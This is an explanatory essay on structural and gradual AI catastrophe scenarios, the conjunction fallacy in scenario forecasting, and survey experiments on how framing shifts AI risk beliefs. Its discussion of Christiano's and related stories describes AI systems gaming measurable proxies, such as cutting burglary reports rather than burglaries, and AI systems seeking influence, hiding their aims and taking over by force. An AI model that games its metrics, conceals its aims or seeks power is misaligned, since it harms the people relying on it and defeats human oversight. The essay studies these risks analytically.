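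## What does a catastrophe with no single cause look like?

In a structural scenario, most people do their jobs well and respond sensibly to their incentives, but the combined result is still a disaster. Readers have nobody to blame, as they would in a story about terrorists or a careless company. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two influential scenarios of this kind. Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise was probably wrong.

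### Getting what can be measured

Trial and error is a good way to find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because a vote is easy to check, but a poor way to help Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on a very large scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure and goals they can't.

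Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 800 of them. The police let an AI system use any method that reduces the number of reports. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and cut reports by 80. A longer, more confusing reporting form would discourage victims until they reported only half of all burglaries, which would cut reports by 300. The system chooses the form because it cuts reports by more, even though it prevents no burglaries.

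In Christiano's story, people at first notice such tricks and correct the measure, but this stops working once the systems become too complicated for people to understand. Officials then need AI to design the corrections, and that AI also learns from something easy to measure. Some countries slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Most people are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone accepts that something is.

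In the second, more violent story, training may produce AI systems that seek influence, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. They stay useful until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. This is also a loss-of-control scenario, because the systems have aims that nobody gave them.

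### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar ending without assuming that any AI seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. People exert some control deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the rest comes from the systems' need for their work.

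The process could begin in the economy. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Once AI can do a job more cheaply, firms that keep their staff lose business to competitors that use AI. Young people stop training for work that AI will soon do, which makes it harder to return to human labor. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to serve households and more reason to serve AI-run businesses.

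Governments change next. A state that taxes wages needs a healthy, educated and cooperative population, but a state funded by taxes on AI companies can neglect its citizens, much as an oil state can. It also needs fewer soldiers and police officers.

AI also removes a cultural safeguard against harmful ideologies. One that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas without human followers.

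Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, citizens will become dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. AI companies can meanwhile spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

In the milder version, called relative disempowerment, people may live well but no longer decide much. If the economy grew sixtyfold while people's incomes only doubled, their share of total income would fall from 60% to 2%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get what they need because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. If land and energy tripled in price, people with doubled incomes could buy a third less of them than before.

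Every AI system in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asks, so a safety test of any single model could find nothing wrong. Chin similarly concludes that much of the remedy would have to come after companies release their models, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

### Weakened societies and sudden shocks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an extremely powerful AI directly causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

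Suppose, on an invented scale, that a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and that AI-related harms lower this limit by 5 a year. The society would survive a cyberattack of size 60 after five years, when the limit is 75, but not after nine years, when it is 55.

Kasirzadeh's own example is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and networks of hijacked household devices attack infrastructure. Then a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Unstable markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore trust or cooperate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

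The same cyberattack could appear in a story about a rogue actor, but Kasirzadeh gives more weight to the years before it, when society lost its ability to cope. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

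Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sorts bad outcomes into five overlapping families:

- catastrophic misuse
- misaligned AI and loss of control
- concentration of power among a few people
- a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries
- a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event or cause explains the result

Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be in the last of these ways, and compares it to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict. This scenario is unrelated to the erratic models in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

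In Barak's example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, rightly or wrongly. Public opposition slows data centre construction, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withholds new models from the public, so only AI companies and the security services can use the best ones. Rumours spread about what those models can do. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and attacks first.

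"Catastrophe through chaos", a similar scenario from 2025, explains why so many problems might arise together. In the scenario, developers can control their AI well enough to make it immensely useful, but don't know how to control a superintelligence, which they reach six months to three years later. At least three companies are within six months of each other. War, terrorism, a seizure of power and rogue AI all become serious possibilities at about the same time, and nobody can tell which will happen first. Each participant blames a rival for leaving it no alternative.

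These scenarios differ in speed. Disempowerment could proceed quietly for a long time, while the chaos might be over within a few years. But they all resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche, because better behaviour by any one person or company would probably not have prevented the disaster.

### The median of what?

"Near-median" is a confusing label for these scenarios because several of their authors don't expect a catastrophe. Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. In a comment on the 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that people avoid catastrophe in the median outcome. In Christiano's median failure, people still avoid the most obvious disasters, such as AI killing them, for a long time. Catastrophe through chaos also came with a note that it was the median catastrophe, not the median future.

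The figures below are invented, for somebody with roughly these views.

| Outcome | Chance | Share of bad outcomes | Assumed harm, in deaths or the equivalent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual failure | 20% | 67% | 50 million | 10 million |
| Misuse or accident | 7% | 23% | 100 million | 7 million |
| Extinction | 3% | 10% | 8.2 billion | 246 million |

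The median of all outcomes is acceptable. Gradual failure makes up two thirds of the bad outcomes, so it includes the median bad outcome, but that outcome is at the 85th percentile of all outcomes, ranked from best to worst. A reader who hears only that gradual failure is "the median scenario" could easily conclude that this person expects it to happen.

Extinction accounts for about 94% of the expected loss, despite its 3% chance. That share depends heavily on the harm assumed for gradual failure. Gradual failure is nearly seven times as likely as extinction, so it would contribute more to the expected loss if it meant that people permanently lost control of their future and that were more than 15% as bad as extinction.

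The shape of the distribution is also open to dispute. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied to Christiano that partial failures would be unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who could no longer do so would go on to lose almost all control. If the 20% in the table split evenly between recovery and total loss of control, the chance of an acceptable outcome would rise to 80%. But the typical bad outcome would then be a worst case, since extinction or total loss of control would make up 13 of the remaining 20 percentage points.

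Christiano suggested that such disagreements partly reflect how optimistic people are overall. People who expect success will think narrow failures are the most realistic, while people who expect disaster will think complete failures are.

No expert consensus supports attributing two thirds of the bad outcomes to gradual failure. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely various scenarios would be if AI caused an existential catastrophe. Their median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each of five scenarios, including both of Christiano's, and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely, and the survey is now more than six years old.

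### Why these stories are hard to tell

Gradual disempowerment would be hard to turn into a film because it has no villain and no date on which the catastrophe happens, and the economy may be booming throughout. Clear warnings may also be rare. Christiano points out that a society that handles small AI failures well might never have a medium-sized one that frightens it into doing more. Barak observes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and worries that the risks of AI may look more like climate change.

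Journalists can misread these stories even when they take them seriously. A Vox article about *What failure looks like* described people becoming irrelevant, but gave the impression that AI would never take over by force. Shulman thought the essay's wording had encouraged this impression, even though AI systems in both stories would end up controlling the world's armies. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and that the first story was misleading about what came next, which might be a robot takeover within about a year. Ending the story before the takeover can make it sound as if nobody gets hurt. Christiano had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still change the outcome then, and it would be far too late once robot armies appeared.

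*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) offers some evidence that less dramatic stories about AI get less attention. It draws on interviews with 25 academics from computing, the arts and other fields in the summer of 2020. The interviewees thought that popular accounts showed AI either as a threat or as the solution to everything, and blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies. They believed more nuanced stories were missing because such stories were less sensational and attracted less advertising money. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Another said that the vivid thought experiments in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

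Chubb and colleagues recorded what experts believed about AI stories, and say they did not survey the stories themselves. Many of the missing stories were about ordinary benefits, such as AI that improves farming or postal sorting, rather than slow catastrophes. Some interviewees dismissed human-level AI as science fiction, which would be much harder to defend now.

### Vague and hard to disprove

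Disempowerment can be relative, which is compatible with rising incomes, or absolute, which is compatible with falling ones. A theory that allows for both risks fitting any outcome. The hot mess scenario has a related problem. Barak calls it a catch-all that combines "none of the above" and "all of the above", and a category that broad will tend to seem likelier than any specific scenario, just as "other scenarios" received the highest median in the 2020 survey.

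Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to track by arguing that complexity is an advantage, because it encourages regulators to monitor how harms interact. This reply is incomplete because regulators would need to know which combinations of harms are dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves that to future research.

Kulveit and colleagues go further by suggesting measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular content people still create. These could test claims about the early steps of the process. If AI came to do most paid work, yet households kept their share of spending and governments remained just as responsive to voters, the central argument would be much weaker. The claim that the process eventually becomes irreversible is much harder to test, because clear confirmation would come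 too late to be useful.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, and that nearly all their feedback loops make matters worse. People who lost their livelihoods to machines have fought back before, like the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and the skilled professionals it threatens may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States.

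Barak also doubts that there will be a permanent underclass. He argues that as long as the United States remains a democracy, voters in economic pain will force the government to respond, since few politicians in either party believe in unrestricted markets on principle.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that democracy is itself at risk. Strikes work when employers can't replace the strikers, and governments listen to protesters partly because they need their taxes and cooperation. AI weakens both kinds of pressure, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by then mostly AI systems, would oppose doing so.

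Resistance therefore has a much better chance if it comes early, while economies still depend on human work. Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than they first appear, because the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Jedlička also does not expect resistance to make the future peaceful. Even before advanced AI arrives, fear of it could cause a social rupture between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. That would make quiet disempowerment less likely, but it could make a hot mess more likely. Barak's list of destabilising factors includes wild swings between rapid deployment and popular backlash.

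### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case that the middle of the distribution isn't catastrophic. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes. They offer "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

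Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on how technologies spread. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and people then adopt the products and adapt to them. A model that passes a medical exam is an invention, but a hospital still has to buy a product built on it, check that it works, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. They expect this to take decades, which would give existing institutions time to keep people in control. An outline of the essay quoted in *AI as Normal Technology* covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

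On this view, most of the 20% in the table would be serious but ordinary problems, such as job losses in particular professions, which societies could correct over time. But Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI improves incrementally, so slow progress alone can't settle the argument. The two sides disagree about whether people will remain necessary. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will be able to do that work as well.

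A 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not show that the essay is wrong. A more serious challenge is that AI progress may stay very fast, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Even a very capable AI could spread slowly, because being able to automate a job is different from replacing the person who does it. But electrification took decades partly because people had to redesign factories around it, and capable AI agents could do much of the equivalent work themselves. If they do, earlier technologies are a poor guide to how much time institutions will have.

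## Does a detailed story make a future seem likelier than it is?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it or see what might cause it. An AI that releases a virus makes a more interesting story than a hospital that takes ten years to approve an AI product, so the virus may seem likelier even if the slow approval is more probable.

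Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Every future in which a company leaks an AI model and terrorists use it is also a future in which the company leaks the model. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

This is the conjunction rule. Somebody who rates the combination as likelier than one of its parts has committed the conjunction fallacy.

### Forecasts with a cause attached

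Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule on forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at a Canadian university how likely various events were in 1983. For each event, half the students judged it alone and half judged it together with a possible cause. That July they repeated the exercise with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

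| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added for the second group | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

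The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers don't distort much. The forecasters thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the break would be if Russia invaded, and that this high figure pulls up their estimate of the two events together.

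Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The students who judged the flood on its own may have forgotten about earthquakes, in which case the detail reminded the others of a real danger. Likewise, someone who had never thought about AI and biology could have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk after reading a story about an engineered virus. But it would be a mistake to think that particular story likelier than an engineered pandemic of any kind.

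People may take "probable" to mean something like "believable", so Tversky and Kahneman tested them with a bet that never mentioned probability. They asked students which sequence of colours would turn up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so it can never be the better bet. But it has a more natural-looking share of greens, and 65% of the students playing for a real $25 chose it.

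### Ten steps at 70%

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find every one of them more likely than not, and could easily finish the story thinking that it will probably come true. Its probability is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or about 3%. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes a similar point about futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite one adds to each prediction. The warning applies just as well to the Sable story, which Yudkowsky later helped to write, if anyone reads it as a forecast.

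The answer depends heavily on the 70% figure. If each of the ten steps had a 90% chance, the whole story would have a 35% chance. A critic can make almost any event look negligible by dividing it into more steps and being slightly too pessimistic about each. The usual mistake is to judge a late step by how unlikely it looks today, when it might be nearly certain once the earlier steps have happened.

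Defenders of detailed scenarios also reply that one story can stand for many. If the virus in the Sable story wouldn't work, Sable might find another way. Ten independent routes to the same catastrophe, each with a probability of 2.8%, would give

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰ ≈ 0.25,

or about a 25% chance that at least one of them happens. The ending can therefore be far likelier than any story about how it comes about.

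But real routes share steps, so they aren't independent. A takeover by virus, by cyberattack or by slow political influence would always need an AI with aims its developers didn't intend and failed to notice. If the ten routes share only their first five steps, each still has a probability of about 3%, but the chance that at least one happens falls from 25% to about 14%, because there is only a 17% chance of getting through the shared steps. The estimates can also share errors. An author who is too confident that AI can hide its aims will be too confident about all ten routes, and adding more routes won't correct the error.

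### Imagining an event

People also judge how likely something is by how readily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did.

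In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined result. This made no further difference, so imagining the result seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

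Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended this in 1982 to events in people's own lives. Some participants imagined winning a contest and others imagined being arrested for a crime, and both groups came to think the event they had imagined was more likely to happen to them. Householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later than those who had only heard about its advantages.

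Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Psychologists later described a disease to students and asked them to imagine catching it. This made the students think they were more likely to get the disease when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were vague and hard to picture. A scenario writer who asks readers to picture something very strange may therefore make it seem less likely to some of them.

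These experiments are old and fairly small, and they mostly measured opinions soon after the exercise. They also concerned events that students already understood, such as winning an election or being arrested, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence.

### What scenarios do to experts

Even experts can assign too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock, who compared expert predictions with what actually happened in a long study, also gave some of the experts scenario exercises. One exercise asked whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was voting on independence. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, then for many detailed versions with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the probabilities added up to 100% for the basic outcomes and 158% on average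 for the detailed versions.

The most open-minded experts did worst in this exercise. Tetlock divides forecasters into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes usually predict better, but here their probabilities added up to 209%. Econlib (2006) adds that the error was greatest among foxes who specialised in the subject. An expert on Canada can presumably think of more ways for the country to break up. Econlib also reports that the exercise made people give higher probabilities to events that didn't happen.

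Rescaling the answers to total 100% doesn't correct the error. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 75% chance of staying together and a 25% chance of breaking up. The expert then imagines six different break-ups, finds each fairly believable and gives each a 10% chance. The break-ups now total 60%, and the whole set totals 135%. After rescaling, Canada has a 56% chance of staying together and a 44% chance of breaking up, although the expert has learned nothing about Canada. Collins notes that in Tetlock's exercise, the foxes' rescaled forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

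Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens next, but the loss of accuracy is harder to generalise from because Canada stayed together. The exercise moved probability away from the status quo, which would have improved the forecasts if the country had split. The same shift might do less harm to forecasts about AI, because AI has changed so fast. Experts can also inflate probabilities when they think about the past. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked specialists in world politics how history might have gone differently. They found that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them.

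Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, and the exercises may work because detailed stories make events seem likelier than they are. Paul Schoemaker, a prominent writer on scenario planning, argued in 1993 that the method uses one set of errors, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another. A manager who is sure that next year's profit margin will be between 8% and 9% has probably dismissed too many possibilities. A vivid story about a price war makes a bad year easier to believe in, so the manager widens the range. MBA students in Schoemaker's experiments widened their ranges after using scenarios, but there was no control group, so some of them might have done so anyway when asked a second time.

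In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students made forecasts up to five decades ahead about matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that had used none.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose among projects such as highways, rail lines and ports. Each expert studied one scenario of the next 30 years, rated the projects in it, and then heard how the projects had fared in the other scenarios. In a workshop at an ocean port, the experts changed 69% of their judgements, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

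After a single scenario, individual experts favoured a project more if it was useful in that scenario and less if it wasn't. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everybody's advice. Still, the pattern is a good reason to worry about officials who read only one AI scenario. An official who reads about a terrorist's virus will probably become keener on screening DNA orders, whether or not the story changes how worried they are overall.

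### Anchoring in government foresight

Governments ask for fictional scenarios about AI partly because they failed to imagine the attacks of September 11. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper by two security scholars, warns that this practice brings errors of its own. One is anchoring, in which a person's first estimate becomes the basis for all later ones, even if it was far too high or too low. Planners who work from a single scenario are especially prone to it. Lifland has the impression that the title of *AI 2027* fixed readers' attention on that year, which would be an example of anchoring.

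Offering several scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem, since a decision-maker may fixate on one of them. Also, if an agency asks futurists to explore one threat, its staff will spend months thinking about it and may come to see it as likelier than the threats nobody asked about.

Montgomery and Nelson's best example comes from the Cold War. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it led to nuclear weapons being put on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. Fiction can have a similar influence. President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot.

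Officials who insist on probabilities make the opposite mistake when they round small ones down to zero. Before September 11, American agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but they considered the plot highly unlikely and didn't act. A scenario can be useful in such cases even if nobody believes its details. A 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack showed that hospitals had too little spare capacity, which would matter in any epidemic.

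Most of the paper applies laboratory findings to government without testing them on officials, and its historical cases are illustrations that suit the argument. Its advice to make a "minimal rewrite of the future" has also aged badly. It rules out scenarios that depend on machine learning methods that don't yet exist, so a planner who followed it in 2020 would have missed much of what AI agents could do by 2026.

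### Which framings gain from detail

None of the experiments above concerned AI catastrophe, so what they imply for the four framings is inference.

The rogue-actor framing probably gains the most credibility from detail, because it comes with a motive. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of Mr P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank what the police might find. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the possibility included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". The motive excludes murders for any other reason, so it can only make the accusation less probable. An extremist's hatred of humanity could likewise make a story about a virus seem likelier than it is.

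Frightening scenarios can also lead to "probability neglect", according to Montgomery and Nelson, in which people respond to how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to its chances. A reader might then support drastic measures against extinction while still thinking it very unlikely. It is less clear whether detail also raises how likely readers think extinction is. Human extinction caused by a superior mind is hard to picture, like the disease with vague symptoms. This may be one reason writers have AI systems do recognisable things. Sable, for example, raises money, hires helpers and hides from its makers, as a human criminal would.

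Scenarios probably put incompetence framings at the greatest disadvantage. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Suppose a terrorist plot has ten steps, each with an 84% chance of success, and an AI company can make 100 different mistakes, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster. The plot has about a 17% chance of succeeding, and the company has about an 18% chance of causing at least one disaster. The plot makes a good story because each step is likely to succeed, but a writer describing the company's failure has to pick one mistake, which readers will correctly consider very unlikely. Real accidents may offset some of this, since people can remember incidents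 like the Medicare breach.

Structural framings have the same difficulty because they involve many routes and none stands out, and they usually lack a motive as well. But an author can add vivid detail if the story has a definite ending. Kasirzadeh's account of the years before 2040 ends with a blackout across three continents, and its chain of causes could make that blackout seem likelier, just as the earthquake made the flood seem likelier. Experts also seem to consider routes that nobody has described, since they rated "other scenarios" highly in the 2020 survey.

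### Correctives

Reading several scenarios is modestly better than reading one. After the experts in the transport workshops had seen all the scenarios, they preferred more flexible ways of making certain investments, which is sensible when nobody knows which future will happen. Phadnis and colleagues also cite an experiment with students, by Meissner and Wulf, in which scenario planning reduced the effect of how a choice was worded. Some researchers would also add numbers. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that uses scenarios to map out alternative futures and uses forecasts to put firm probabilities on events within them. The forecasts could at least help people notice when an appealing scenario is turning out to be wrong.

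The evidence for training is better. During a multi-year forecasting tournament, organisers gave some participants less than an hour of instruction a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare case where training people to overcome their biases worked. The lessons covered either probability or scenario development. People learned to start with how often similar events had happened before, to consider best and worst cases, and to make sure their probabilities added up to 100%, a check that would have caught the 158% in Tetlock's exercise. Starting with past frequencies is much harder for an AI catastrophe, because there has never been one.

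Changing the question can help too. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the share who made this error fell to 31%. When the question asked about "how many of the 100 participants" instead of percentages, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it fell to 11%.

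A reader of an AI scenario could try something similar by imagining 1,000 versions of the next ten years. The reader would estimate in how many an engineered virus kills a million people, then in how many of those the killers used AI, and then in how many of those a start-up had leaked the model. No answer can be larger than the one before, so adding detail can't make the story more probable. The method may work less well here than it did for heart attacks, because people can't count possible futures as they can count men in a survey. It also won't correct a first estimate that is far too high.

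## Do different framings change what people believe about AI risk?

People usually become somewhat more worried after reading about the dangers of AI. Researchers have found this repeatedly, mostly by giving volunteers something to read and asking for their opinions straight afterwards. They know much less about whether people respond differently depending on what causes the danger, because hardly any experiment has compared scenarios involving a terrorist, a careless company, a race between states and an AI with its own aims.

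### How far one text moves people

Reading a single sentence about AI's benefits or dangers has very little effect on support for developing it. In the experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some Americans read that AI could make people safer and improve lives, while others read that it brought many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither sentence. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

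Reading one short article changed how people expected AI to affect society in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. More than 3,000 Americans rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, some read a matching article on its risks, and others read only a short definition of AI. Compared with people who read only the definition, those who read about benefits gave ratings 0.40 points more positive, and those who read about risks gave ratings 0.80 points more negative. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits didn't reduce it.

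Each article combined many arguments, so nobody can tell which worked. The risks were mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to arguments about extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but had no such check for people who saw only the definition. Ordinary readers often skim, so they might react less.

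In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans for their opinions on AI before and after they read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. After reading, participants saw AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. The answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable. The shift on safety testing is less certain than it looks, because the questions differed before and after the reading and always came in the same order. Some of the drop in confidence could have come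 from the second set of questions.

The result for loss of control, a central theme of extinction warnings, was inconclusive. With only 97 readers, the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

### Wording and tone

That experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers. Another 718 people read explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

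The two versions are close to equivalence frames, since they give the same information in different words. The articles about catastrophe gave readers different information, and their opinions changed. Critics have good reasons to dislike phrases such as "the AI thinks", but removing them from a scenario probably won't change how frightening people find it, at least after one reading.

Tone has some effect. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One discussed only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

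The fearful article raised readers' assessment of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk at 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found it less credible, which offset part of the effect. The hopeful article contained information about safeguards that the fearful one lacked, so the two differed in both tone and content. Johanna also cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

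### Different causes of the same catastrophe

The closest thing to a direct comparison of causes is an informal 2024 poll of about 570 Americans. It used the arguments from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list that reduces each argument to a few steps. Two people who had worked on the list ran the poll in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. Some read a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

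The authors of the list did not sort the arguments by framing, so the middle column below is an interpretation.

| Argument | Closest framing | Rise in p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| People with much more power choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic | Rogue-actor, including leaders of trusted institutions | Among the largest |
| AI speeds up dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | Rogue-actor | Among the largest |
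| Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Structural | Among the largest |
| AI becomes a superior "species", or a capable agent with harmful goals | Loss of control, usually told as a worst case | Middle |
| People leave most decisions to AI because it makes better ones | Structural | Middle |
| Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work | Incompetence, loosely | Among the smallest |
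| Competition pushes everyone into risky behaviour | Structural | Among the smallest |

Arguments about people and familiar processes getting out of hand were more persuasive than arguments about hostile new agents, which gives a little support to rogue-actor framings. Some structural arguments were persuasive, some moderately so, and others unpersuasive, so whether an argument is structural seems to be a poor predictor of how well it persuades.

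The ranking of the arguments is too uncertain to support much more than that. In the largest round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, on an average estimate of 24%. Each of the 11 arguments had about 45 readers, of whom perhaps nine raised their estimates and seven lowered theirs, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

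The control argument, that AI will be good at music, raises an even bigger problem with the ratings. It ranked third from the bottom for raising risk estimates but third from the top for how compelling participants found it. They may just have agreed with its claim about music. If so, the ratings don't measure whether an argument convinced them that humanity is in danger. One participant rated an argument four out of five, then lowered their risk estimate from 26% to zero.

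People also gave lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons, possibly because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem normal. This makes p(doom) harder to compare across polls.

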